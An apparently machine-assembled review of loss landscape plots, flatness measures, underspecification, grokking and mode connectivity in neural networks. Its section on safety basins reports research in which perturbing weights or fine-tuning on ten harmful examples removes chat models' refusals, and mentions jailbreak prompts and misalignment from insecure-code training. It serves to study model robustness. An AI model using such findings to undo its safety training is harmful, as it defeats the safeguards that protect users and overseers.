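# How far loss landscape pictures and flatness measures mislead about learned solutions

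## Weights, functions and the question of what training selects

The loss landscape of a neural network is its training loss as a function of all its weights. Researchers plot this landscape around a trained network, measure how steeply the loss rises there, or estimate the size of the surrounding low-loss region. They use the results to draw conclusions about what the network has learned and how it will behave on new data, but some of these conclusions hold up much better than others.

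### The loss and its curvature

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds using its own weights, then applies a fixed nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The values of the weights determine which function the network computes from inputs to outputs. Training data are the examples used to choose the weights, and test data are examples kept out of training. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, treats good predictions on test data as a sign that the network has picked up real regularities instead of memorizing the training pairs.

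The training loss summarizes the network's errors on all the training examples in one number, such as the average squared difference between the network's output and the right answer. Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step. At the current weights w, it computes the gradient ∇L(w), the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, and moves to w − η∇L(w), where η is a small positive step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient from a small random batch of examples instead, which takes less computation but makes the gradient noisier.

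A minimum is a setting of the weights from which no small change lowers the loss. Training runs mostly stop near a minimum rather than exactly at one. With the usual loss for classification, there may be no minimum, because once the network classifies every training example correctly, larger outputs make its answers more confident and can always lower the loss a little further. A "solution" is, more loosely, any setting of the weights with low training loss.

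Take a network with a single weight. At a minimum w₀ the slope is zero, so the second derivative L″(w₀) decides how fast the loss rises nearby: a small move d adds about ½L″(w₀)d². With n weights the second derivatives fill an n × n matrix, the Hessian, whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j moves. There are always n mutually perpendicular directions in which this matrix reduces to n separate curvatures h₁, …, hₙ, its eigenvalues. A move with components d₁, …, dₙ along those directions raises the loss by about

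½(h₁d₁² + … + hₙdₙ²).

If one eigenvalue is 100 and another is 0.01, a step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 along the first eigenvector and by 0.00005 along the second. If an eigenvalue is zero, the loss does not rise in that direction in this approximation.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) describes a minimum in one dimension as flat if the error is roughly the same across a wide region around it, and sharp otherwise. It adds that flatness has no single definition in higher dimensions, and that different papers measure slightly different things under the same name.

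### One function, many weights

A point in the landscape is a list of weights. Every such point has a function that goes with it, but the point and the function are different objects, and ordinary talk about "the network" covers both. The smallest example that separates them has two weights, a and b:

f(x) = abx.

Suppose we train a model that computes abx, where a and b are its weights, to match f(x) = x. The loss is the average of (abx − x)² over the training inputs. If the squared inputs average 1, the loss equals (ab − 1)², which is zero wherever ab = 1. The minima therefore form a hyperbola with two branches, which includes the points (1, 1), (10, 0.1) and (−2, −0.5). The model computes f(x) = x at every point on this curve. Dinh and colleagues call such weight settings observationally equivalent, meaning that they give the same output for every input.

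The distance between two sets of weights is a poor guide to how much their functions differ. In a model whose output is proportional to the product of its two weights, moving the weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) covers a distance of about 9 but leaves the function unchanged, while moving them from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1) covers only 0.14 and increases every output by 21%.

Full-size networks have the same freedom. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's weights by it leaves the function unchanged, because scaling a ReLU's input by a positive number scales its output by the same number. Dinh and colleagues point out that this alone gives each non-trivial function infinitely many weight settings. Any quantity computed from the weights may therefore take many values for the same function.

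### What the training data leave open

Anyone using the two-weight model gets the same outputs whichever minimum training reaches. In other models the choice of minimum usually matters, because the training data fix the outputs only on the training inputs, and different minima can give different outputs on other inputs.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) uses the example of addition modulo 5, where the answer is the remainder after division by 5. The training data are three sums: 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A lookup table of these sums and the rule of addition modulo 5 both have zero training loss, but only the rule reliably gives the correct answer for 2 + 4, which is 1. The complete table has 25 entries, so the 22 that are not in the training data can be filled in 5²² ways, giving about 2.4 quadrillion functions with zero training loss. The count is far larger at the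 sizes researchers actually train on. The networks in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained on 1,882 of the 9,409 sums modulo 97, and the number of complete tables that agree with those 1,882 entries has almost 15,000 digits.

Networks can represent a great many of the silly tables. Freeborn recounts the 2017 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, in which networks fitted random labels without error, although networks of the same design generalized well when the labels were real. Training on arithmetic tables also produces both memorizing and generalizing solutions. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on 30% of the sums modulo 113. It soon got all the training sums right but mastered the others only after around 10,000 passes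 through the data, a delay called grokking. The researchers examined the trained network and found that it turns each number into an angle and adds by rotating around a circle. But networks don't always get past memorizing. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) also tried a table for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97. Even with 95% of the entries in the training set, their network memorized those and did not work out the rest in the time they gave it.

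So moving along the low-loss region of a network like this can change what the network computes, unlike moving along the curve ab = 1. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) includes a simulation of modular addition in which the training loss stays at exactly zero throughout, yet the network begins to answer unseen sums correctly after about 1,000 steps.

Zhao asks, "Among all zero-error solutions, which one does gradient descent find?" In this report, selection means which of several solutions with equal or nearly equal training loss a training procedure ends at. In simple models the answer is exact. For example, suppose a model predicts ux₁ + vx₂ from two inputs and has a single training example, with inputs 1 and 2 and correct answer 1. Every pair of weights with u + 2v = 1 fits, and this time different pairs are different functions. Gradient descent from u = v = 0 can only move in the direction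 (1, 2), because the gradient always points along the training input. It ends at u = 0.2, v = 0.4, which is the fitting pair with the smallest sum of squares.

Suppose we now replace u by p² and v by q², and run gradient descent on p and q with very small steps from a tiny, equal start. Each weight now moves at a rate proportional to its own size, so weights close to zero move slowly, and v grows at twice the proportional rate of u. When v reaches a useful size, u is still close to zero, and the smaller the start, the nearer training comes to u = 0, v = 0.5. On the new input (1, 0), the first model predicts 0.2 and the second predicts almost zero. Both models fit the same data perfectly, but their predictions differ here because gradient descent ran in different coordinates.

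In the sum table example, testing on unseen sums exposes the lookup table, but a good test set does not always reveal differences between predictors. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They found such pipelines in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health-record prediction. Changing something as arbitrary as the random seed left the ordinary test score where it was but changed the results of stress tests, which probe a model with altered inputs, shifted data or particular subgroups.

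D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar fault, in which a model learns a shortcut that improves its predictions on data from the training source. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. Retraining that classifier would probably produce the same defect. With underspecification, the defect appears in some training runs but not others, and the ordinary test score does not reveal it.

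### Three questions for any measure

Someone might compute a number from a trained network, such as a curvature, a volume or the sum of the squared weights, as a guide to what training has produced. The sum of the squared weights is the easiest to try.

The sum of squared weights describes the weights, not the function they compute. In the two-weight model, it is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), but the function is the same at both points.

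A measure correlates with test performance if, across many trained networks, those with a lower value also tend to have a smaller generalization gap. This gap is the difference between performance on the training data and on unseen data from the same source. Power and colleagues ended their paper with a plan to test for this correlation with flatness, using their arithmetic tables. Finding one would be useful, but it would not show whether flatness helps cause the smaller gap or only accompanies something else that does.

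*Does it foretell selection?* Here the measure has to tell, among solutions that fit the training data equally well, which one training will reach.

People tend to conflate these questions, but answering one does not answer the others. Test error describes the function and trivially matches test performance, but it does not explain why training ends at one solution rather than another. The sum of squares can change when the function does not, yet it identifies the exact end point in Zhao's example when descent starts from zero in u and v. It may also do so in networks. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) argues that, with enough training data, the rule needs smaller weights than the memorized table to produce equally strong outputs, so weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights, pushes training towards the rule. Because training changes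 the weights, a property of the weights can influence it even if no user of the finished network could observe that property. However, predictions based on such a property depend on how the network is parameterized, as the descent in p and q shows.

### Where the interest in flatness came from

Flat minima first drew interest because they can be described in fewer bits. Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, applied a principle from statistics that the best model of some data minimizes the bits needed to write down the model plus the bits needed to write down its errors. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, connected the number of bits needed for the model to the shape of the loss. Each weight needs many digits at a sharp minimum, where a small rounding error spoils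 the fit, but rough values are enough at a flat one. For example, a weight between −10 and 10 takes about 4 bits to specify if it tolerates an error of 0.5 either way, and about 14 if it tolerates only 0.0005. They argued that a network that needs fewer bits is simpler and so should overfit less. Later work usually cites their journal article, *Flat Minima* (1997).

They also had an algorithm that searched for flat minima, and early results in its favour. On a noisy two-class problem with 200 training points, where the lowest possible error rate is 9.27%, ten ordinary networks ended on average 1.22 percentage points above that minimum, and ten networks trained with the new method ended 0.08 points above it. That is a large gap, but the method had also switched off all but one of the hidden units, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of flatness from the benefit of a smaller network.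 Their argument is also about the number of bits needed to write down the weights, and many weight settings can produce the same function, some of which take many more bits to write down than others.

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, came to the subject through underspecification. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) observe that most current methods for shaping a model's behaviour, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples or training on human preferences, work by changing the training data. If the data leave several solutions open, a model may behave as intended in every test and differently once it is in use. They take a broad low-loss region around a solution as a sign that the solution is simple, and warn that training might favour a simple, unwanted solution over the more complex intended one, even where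 the unwanted one fits the data slightly worse. Their argument comes from Bayesian learning theory, and it applies to real training only under the hypothesis that SGD shares the Bayesian preference for broad low-loss regions.

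## Pictures of the loss around one solution

The familiar pictures of loss landscapes are surface plots, with a trained network at the bottom of a smooth bowl or among jagged peaks. A network with a million weights has a landscape with a million dimensions, but a surface plot can show only two directions through it. Much of what the plot shows depends on which two the researcher chooses.

### How researchers draw the plots

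Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, gave the recipe that later plots usually follow. It starts from the trained weights w and two lists of random numbers, δ and η, each as long as the list of weights and drawn from a normal distribution. After rescaling both lists, the researcher picks a grid of values for α and β, sets the weights to w + αδ + βη at each grid point, and computes the loss on the training data:

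f(α, β) = L(w + αδ + βη).

The trained network is at α = β = 0, and the height of the surface at every other point is the loss of a network that nobody trained.

The rescaling matters because a step of fixed length barely affects a network with large weights but can badly disrupt one with small weights, even if both compute the same function. Li and colleagues demonstrated this by training a nine-layer image classifier once with batches of 128 images and once with batches of 8,192, then plotting the loss along the straight line between the two solutions. Without weight decay, the small-batch solution looked wide and the large-batch one looked sharp. With weight decay, the reverse was true, although the small-batch network had the lower test error both times. The difference in apparent sharpness reflected the size of the weights. Small batches mean more updates in each pass through the data,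 so weight decay shrinks the weights further, which makes the solution look sharper.

Their remedy is filter normalization. A filter is the group of weights that produces one output channel of a layer or, in a fully connected layer, the output of one neuron. Let dᵢⱼ be the part of the random direction that belongs to filter j of layer i, and wᵢⱼ the weights of that filter. The rule is

dᵢⱼ ← (dᵢⱼ / ‖dᵢⱼ‖) · ‖wᵢⱼ‖,

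where ‖ ‖ stands for the square root of the sum of squares. A step of α = 0.1 then moves every filter by 10% of its own size. In the two-weight model, with each weight counted as a filter, a step t along the direction (a, b) changes the product ab from 1 to (1 + t)². That holds at (1, 1) and at (10, 0.1) alike, so the two plots agree, as they should for one function.

*Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) covers rescaling by weight, filter, layer and whole model. It reports that filter normalization limits the size of the weights but does not stop the layer outputs of some networks from exploding as the weights move.

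### Skip connections and smooth bowls

Li and colleagues used their plots to compare network designs. They trained image classifiers with 20, 56 and 110 layers, with and without skip connections, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A skip connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output, so a signal can bypass those layers. At 20 layers, the connections hardly affected the plot. At 56 and 110 layers, the plots showed steep ridges and pits around the networks without skip connections, but smooth bowls around those with them. The contour at 0.1 had almost the same width and shape for the 110-layer network with skip connections as for the 20-layer one.

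They suggest that this helps explain why very deep networks need skip connections. A random starting point probably falls inside the smooth region of the landscape with skip connections, but on the chaotic plateau of the landscape without them, where the gradient gives little guidance. In line with this, SGD could not train a 156-layer network without skip connections.

They also report that solutions that look flatter in filter-normalized plots had lower test error, across batch sizes and network designs. But they judged flatness by eye, and the networks also differed in depth, width or training settings, which can themselves affect test error.

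### What a random direction averages

How much of the landscape around a solution does such a plot capture? Close to the solution, where the slope is zero, the answer follows from the Hessian. A direction of length 1 in N dimensions, with components d₁, …, d_N along the eigenvectors, has curvature h₁d₁² + … + h_N d_N². The squares of the components add up to 1, and a random direction favours no eigenvector over another, so each square averages 1/N. The curvature therefore averages

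(h₁ + … + h_N) / N = tr(H) / N,

where tr(H), the trace of the Hessian, is the sum of its eigenvalues. If most eigenvalues are near zero, the standard deviation around this average is close to √(2(h₁² + … + h_N²)) / N.

Suppose a network has 1,000,000 weights, and its Hessian has 10,000 eigenvalues of +1, 1,000 eigenvalues of −1 and zeros for the rest. The loss falls in 1,000 independent directions, so this point is a saddle. A random direction has on average 1% of its squared length in the uphill directions and 0.1% in the downhill ones, so its curvature averages 0.01 − 0.001 = 0.009, with a standard deviation of about 0.00015. The plot would curve downwards only if the curvature were about sixty standard deviations below average, so in practice every random plot of this saddle looks like a bowl. A step of length 1 along one of the downhill eigenvectors would lower the loss by 0.5, while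 the same step in a typical random direction would raise it by 0.0045. A minimum with 9,000 eigenvalues of +1 and zeros for the rest would produce practically the same picture.

Filter normalization gives filters with large weights more influence on the average curvature, but the plot still shows an average. The plotted curvature varies between random draws by an amount that depends on the eigenvalues. In the example above, the standard deviation is under 2% of the average. If a single huge eigenvalue makes up nearly all of the trace, the standard deviation is about 140% of the average, and two draws can give visibly different bowls. *Roughness Index for Loss Landscapes of Neural Network Models* (2021) describes this dependence on the random draw as a significant limitation of filter-normalized plots.

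Li and colleagues note that a plot can look convex (curving upwards everywhere) when the landscape is not, because apparent convexity only means that the positive curvatures dominate on average. As a check, they computed the most negative and most positive eigenvalues at each point of their plots and mapped the ratio of their sizes. In smooth regions, the negative eigenvalues were comparatively small. For a DenseNet, a design with many skip connections, they were below 1% of the size of the positive ones over a large part of the plot. This is a good check on how strong the hidden negative curvature is, but the loss can still decrease along a direction where that curvature is weak.

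### Choosing the directions from the Hessian

In *Visualizing High-Dimensional Loss Landscapes with Hessian Directions*, Böttcher and Wheeler (2022) derived the link between random plots and the trace of the Hessian, and tested how often such plots reveal a saddle. They started with artificial loss functions with known Hessian eigenvalues. About three quarters of random planes showed a saddle when there were equal numbers of uphill and downhill directions, but only about 0.5% of 10,000 random planes did when there was a moderate surplus of uphill directions.

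One proposal is to plot the loss along the Hessian eigenvectors with the most positive and most negative eigenvalues. The full Hessian of a network with 855,770 weights would have more than 700 billion entries, but finding these eigenvectors doesn't require computing the whole matrix. An algorithm can find them by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the Hessian, and each multiplication takes only two rounds of the gradient computation already used in training.

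They tried this on two CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with SGD. In ResNet-56, which has 855,770 weights, the largest and smallest Hessian eigenvalues were 5,007.9 and −16.4. In DenseNet-121, which has about 7 million, they were 1,937.5 and −109.1, so the strongest negative curvature was nearly 6% as large as the strongest positive curvature. For both networks, the loss looked like a bowl when plotted along random directions and like a saddle when plotted along Hessian directions.

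For DenseNet-121, Böttcher and Wheeler moved along the eigenvector with negative curvature, a direction the random plot did not show. They reached a training loss less than a tenth of the loss at the solution, and less than a tenth of the lowest value in the random plot. The test loss at that point was high, so the weights there fit the training images better than the solution does but do worse on new ones. They advise against using flatness in a random plot as a measure of generalization.

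Plots along Hessian directions have the opposite weakness, because they show only the two most extreme curvatures. They leave out the many directions in between, so they give little information about how a typical change to the weights would affect the loss.

### What the pictures are good for

A random plot that shows a problem is more reliable than one that shows none. Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, applied Li and colleagues' method to computer animation, where a program searches for the control signals that make a simulated body balance or walk. They also tested it on simple functions with known shapes. They found that the plots hid many problems but rarely showed false ones (low sensitivity and high specificity).

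A long, narrow valley makes gradient descent slow, but a random plane through a quadratic valley usually shows it as rounder than it is, and never as narrower. Bumps and downward curves in a plot are real, because every height is the true loss at some setting of the weights. The ridges that Li and colleagues drew around deep networks without skip connections therefore exist. However, Hämäläinen and colleagues point out that a plane can make one low region look like two separate optima if the region is bent like a banana and the plane cuts through both ends.

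The plots also miss other solutions. Hämäläinen and colleagues plotted a function with two peaks, centring the plane on the higher one. As they added dimensions, the other peak lay further from the plane and disappeared from the plot. A random plot around a trained network will likewise tend to leave out the other solutions that training could have reached, so it does little to explain why training reached this one.

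Their best evidence in favour of the plots comes from a simulated humanoid. A program can search directly for a sequence of movements or train a neural network to choose them. In the plots, the landscape for direct search became noisier as the movements got longer, while the network's stayed smooth. The training results matched the plots, and once the movements reached ten seconds, the network performed far better than direct search.

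*Neuro-Visualizer* (2023), which introduces a method for plotting the loss on a curved sheet instead of a flat plane, defends loss landscape plots by comparing them to maps. A Mercator map distorts areas near the poles but preserves angles, so it is good for navigation. On this view, a landscape plot is also valid for some purposes if its users know the distortions. This is a fair defence of using different plots for different jobs, but a world map still includes the regions it distorts, whereas a random plane leaves out nearly all of the landscape. *FuNNscope* (2022), a tool for exploring the landscapes of small networks, calls these plots slices rather than projections and compares them to an MRI image of a single plane through the brain. A slice is adequate for comparing average curvature or finding obvious roughness, but it cannot establish that a solution is a minimum or that no small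 change to the weights would do damage.

### Safety basins in language models

Researchers have since drawn similar plots for language models, often with a benchmark score in place of the training loss. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved the weights of four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in random directions and tested each altered model on 80 harmful requests. They recorded the attack success rate, the share of requests that the model does not refuse. They rescaled the directions layer by layer, so α = 0.5 means a change half as large as the layer's own weights.

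In all four models, the attack success rate stayed low around the original weights and then jumped abruptly. Peng and colleagues call the flat region a safety basin. Their sample outputs from LLaMA2-7B-chat illustrate its edge. At α = −0.25 along one direction, the model still correctly added up a start-up's spending over two years, but it also began to write a guide to making computer viruses. At +0.25, it refused the virus request but got the sum wrong. At ±0.5, it produced gibberish.

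The VISAGE score, computed from these plots, is the average safety margin over random changes up to α = 0.5. It was proposed as a forecast of how well a model's safety survives fine-tuning. LLaMA2 scored 85.3 and Vicuna 73.3. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, LLaMA2 complied with 85.2% of 520 harmful requests and Vicuna with 89.2%. The model with the higher score complied less often, as forecast, but this is only one comparison, and fine-tuning had largely undone the safety training of both models.

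The shape of the basin also depends on the test. Peng and colleagues gave LLaMA2 six jailbreak prompts, requests worded to get around a model's safety training. Four of them worked on the original weights, but some slightly altered versions of the model resisted much better, so the original was no longer at the safest point of the plot.

Peng and colleagues considered the basin shape unique to safety, because scores on school and university subjects declined gradually as the weights moved. But Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, also found basins for general knowledge, mathematics and coding when they marked each generated answer as right or wrong. The surface was smooth when they used the probability that the model assigns to the right text. Pass-or-fail marking flattens a plot because the score cannot change until some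 answer flips. Chen and colleagues argue that this does not fully explain the basins, because models inside them often phrased their answers differently and still reached the right result. That is evidence of robustness, but the loss may still vary where a benchmark score is flat.

Some basins have flatter floors than others. In Qwen2.5-7B, the mathematics score stayed at 0.84 up to a noise level of 0.0015 per weight. The coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.80 as noise rose to 0.003, then to 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. Basin width also varied with model size. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion weights, hardly had a basin, while the 32-billion-weight model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's.

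### Random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions

Chen and colleagues call a plot along a random direction the "most-case" landscape, and they supported the name with 100,000 random samples. For Qwen2.5-7B, they could say with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions left the safety score unchanged at the noise level they tested. They then used an optimizer to search for the most damaging direction of the same length. Along that direction, every ability collapsed at the smallest step they plotted. Both pictures of the model are accurate, even though only the first shows a wide basin.

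*AsFT* (2025) proposes a way to keep fine-tuning inside the safety basin, which it defines as the set of moves along two random directions that keep the attack success rate below a threshold. A model can satisfy this definition even if a small move in another direction would sharply raise its attack success rate.

Fine-tuning follows gradients, so its direction is far from random. Chen and colleagues plotted how Qwen2.5-7B's safety and other abilities change in the directions of three fine-tuned models. The safety plot towards an official fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B resembled the plot for a random direction. The basin was narrower towards a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. Safety collapsed quickly towards a model fine-tuned for ten steps on harmful requests, while the other abilities survived. Other researchers had found that training on code with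 hidden security flaws makes models broadly misaligned, so Chen and colleagues also compared the gradient from this training with the gradient from training on safe code. The safety basin was much narrower in the insecure direction, but the basin for general knowledge was about equally wide in both.

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) also plots the loss along directions built from gradients instead of random ones, and compares the plots from before and after fine-tuning. It takes their similar shapes as evidence that the regions relevant to safety keep their structure. The plots cover only the chosen directions, so they might not show harm along others.

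Random basins may still help predict how much ordinary fine-tuning makes a model forget. Chen and colleagues trained one small language model normally and another with random noise added to its weights, which widened its basin. They then fine-tuned both on Alpaca. The loss on the kind of text the models were first trained on rose from 2.94 to 3.49 in the normal model and from 2.97 to 3.37 in the one trained with noise.

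They also proved a limit on how far fine-tuning can lower a model's average score under random weight noise, given the distance the weights move. This bound holds for every direction, including the worst. For Qwen2.5-7B, the random basin has a radius of about 251, but the region protected by the bound has a radius of only about 0.01. Every fine-tuning run they measured left the protected region, and the shortest, on harmful requests, moved the weights by 0.071.

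## Lines, paths and basins between solutions

A random plane through a trained network almost always misses the other solutions. To compare two particular sets of weights, w₀ and w₁, researchers blend them in varying proportions,

w(α) = (1 − α)w₀ + αw₁,

and plot the loss as α goes from 0 to 1. This plot doesn't depend on a random choice of direction, but training may never have come near the blends in the middle.

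### From the starting weights to the solution

Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, measured the loss along the straight line from a network's random starting weights to its trained ones. They tried seven models, including several classifiers for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For the MNIST classifiers, the loss fell smoothly all the way. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, it had one low bump near the start. They concluded that SGD works because these tasks are "relatively easy to optimize".

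They found the same shape in the two-weight model. On the line from (0.1, 0.1) to the solution (1, 1), both weights equal t, so the loss is (1 − t²)². It starts at 0.98, barely changes at first, and then drops to zero without ever rising.

Larger networks behave differently. Frankle (2020, *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*) confirmed the smooth descent on MNIST, then tested two CIFAR-10 classifiers and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the loss stayed near its starting value for most of the line. For ResNet-50, the loss was measured at 100 evenly spaced points and did not drop until the very end.

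Frankle also drew lines to the solution from later points in training. For the CIFAR-10 networks, a barrier (a stretch where the loss rises) appeared on lines starting as early as step 16 of 62,560, and for ResNet-50 from about step 256 of 112,590. Lines from much later steps again had no barrier. One explanation Frankle offers is that the loss at the starting weights is so high that almost any line away from them appears to have no barrier.

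Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation*, trace the long plateau, which looks like a sign of difficulty, to simple arithmetic. A network's last layer usually adds a constant, called a bias, to the score of each class. If the starting weights are small, the weights in every layer of the blend at α are roughly α times their trained values. With r layers, the part of the output that depends on the input is therefore multiplied by about αʳ, while the last-layer biases are multiplied only by α. In a 16-layer network at α = 0.9, the biases keep 90% of their size but the input-dependent part keeps about 19%. At α = 0.5, the input-dependent part keeps less than 0.002%. The network then picks the class with the largest bias for every image, and the error stays at the level of guessing.

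Wang and colleagues proved that this happens in fully connected networks with small starting weights and unequal biases. When they trained networks without biases, the plateau in the error became much shorter or disappeared. The biases can become unequal even if every class has the same number of examples. In a simplified model, they proved that the class the network learns last ends up with the largest bias.

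### Line shape, difficulty and test accuracy

Networks with a barrier on the line can be easy to train. In *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021) trained hundreds of small classifiers on MNIST and a similar set of clothing pictures, and kept those that fitted their data well, with a training loss below 0.1. With SGD and batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, the loss did not rise along any of the lines at step sizes up to 0.1, but it rose along 83% of them at a step size of 1.0. With Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, the loss rose along 17% of the lines at 0.001 and all of them at 0.03.

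They also drew lines to the same solutions from random weights not used in training. These lines had the same shape as the originals, rising where the originals rose and falling steadily where they did, so the shape can't reflect obstacles that training met. Lucas and colleagues also found no clear relation between the shape and generalization.

Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, tested that relation. They changed one part of the training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a time, mostly with ten runs per setting, and compared the loss along the line with the final test accuracy. The loss fell steadily along the line both with pretraining on ImageNet, which raised test accuracy, and with less training data, which lowered it. The best amount of weight decay produced a long plateau, and more weight decay also produced a plateau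 but gave lower accuracy.

In another experiment, they took networks with a barrier on the line, reset the weights to the top of the barrier and trained again. Although the loss there was higher than at the random start, training was faster, test accuracy was higher, and the new line had no barrier. This result comes from five runs without weight decay, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a barrier marks a bad region for training.

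Lucas and colleagues suggested that the loss rises along the line from the initial to the trained weights when training moves the weights far, and their own networks fitted this pattern. Vlaar and Frankle found an exception in networks trained with a fixed step size. The loss fell steadily along the line at step sizes of 0.1 and 0.001 but not at 0.01, even though the weights move furthest at 0.1. The networks trained at 0.01 also had the best test accuracy of the three.

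### Training paths in two dimensions

A plot along a straight line does not show the route that training took. Li and colleagues, among others, have drawn that route with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the weights recorded during training vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Plots on the first two directions typically show a smooth curve bending towards the solution, and those two directions account for most of the variation. This makes training look as if it follows a nearly two-dimensional channel through the landscape.

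But a random walk with no landscape gives much the same picture, as Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*. In a space with far more dimensions than the walk has steps, random steps are almost exactly perpendicular to one another. If each step has length 1, then by Pythagoras' theorem the positions at steps s and t are √|s − t| apart, whichever way the walk went. The shape of a PCA plot depends only on the distances between the recorded points, so all such walks produce the same plot.

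For a long walk of n steps, the position along the k-th direction at step t is proportional to

(1/k) · cos(πkt/n),

and that direction holds a share 6/(π²k²) of the variation. The first direction holds 61% and the second 15%, although the walk spread over thousands of dimensions without preferring any. Because cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1, the plot of the second direction against the first is a parabola. Other pairs of directions give more intricate loops, known as Lissajous curves.

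Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared this with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for 150,000 steps. Its path over 1,500 steps in the middle of training strongly resembled a random walk. The main difference was that the first direction held more of the variation than it does in a random walk, especially near the start and end of training, which suggests a steady drift. So a path plot can carry information about training only in how it departs from the random-walk curve.

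The choice of directions in a PCA plot is also biased. In a bowl-shaped landscape, the weights soon get pulled back along steep directions but can move far along shallow ones. After enough steps, the shallow directions dominate the plot even if there are relatively few of them, and the plot leaves out the steepest directions.

In *GradVis*, Chatzimichailidis, Pfreundt and colleagues (2019) plotted the training of a small image classifier this way and saw the expected curve. They judged such plots useless because the curve is always the same. They propose drawing the path along the two Hessian eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which avoids the random-walk effect.

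### Low-loss curves between trained networks

In 2018, two groups independently found that if researchers train the same network twice from different random starts, a curved path of low loss connects the two solutions. The straight line between them usually crosses a region of very high loss, which wrongly suggests that the solutions lie in separate valleys.

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, fix the two trained networks as end points and place a third set of weights, the bend, between them. They repeatedly pick a random point on the path, compute the gradient of the loss at that point, and move the bend to lower the loss there. A path made of two straight segments is often enough to keep the loss low, and a smooth curve with one adjustable point also works. The table gives their highest test errors on the straight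 line between the two networks and on the smooth curve.

| Network and data | Worse end point | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 90.0% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 5.7% | 80.0% | 6.2% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 4.6% | 66.6% | 4.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 29.9% | 99.0% | 31.2% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 24.4% | 98.8% | 26.1% |

CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes instead of ten, so the middle of both VGG-16 lines is no better than guessing.

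Constant accuracy along a path is not impressive by itself. Garipov and colleagues describe a trivial path for simple ReLU networks that shrinks the first network's weights towards zero and then grows the second's. If the biases are scaled to match, the shrinking doesn't change any predicted label. But the training loss rises substantially on that path, while it stays low on the path they found.

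The networks along their curves also make different predictions, so moving along a curve changes the function and not only the weights that express it. For ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, averaging the predictions of 50 networks along one curve gave a test error of 21.0%. Averaging only the two end points gave 22.0%, and averaging three independently trained networks gave 21.0%.

In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) used a method from chemistry to find paths between solutions. They placed a chain of points between two solutions and moved each point towards lower loss, but only at right angles to the chain, so that the points didn't slide back to the ends. They used ten solutions for each network design. In the ResNets and DenseNets, the test images that any two solutions got wrong overlapped by at most 70%. The loss along the paths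 stayed close to its value at the solutions, while the test error rose slightly.

They conjecture that all the low-loss weights of such a network form a single connected region. The evidence covers only solutions that ordinary training finds. *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton, Maddox and colleagues, 2021) extended this evidence from curves to multi-dimensional low-loss regions that join many independently trained networks.

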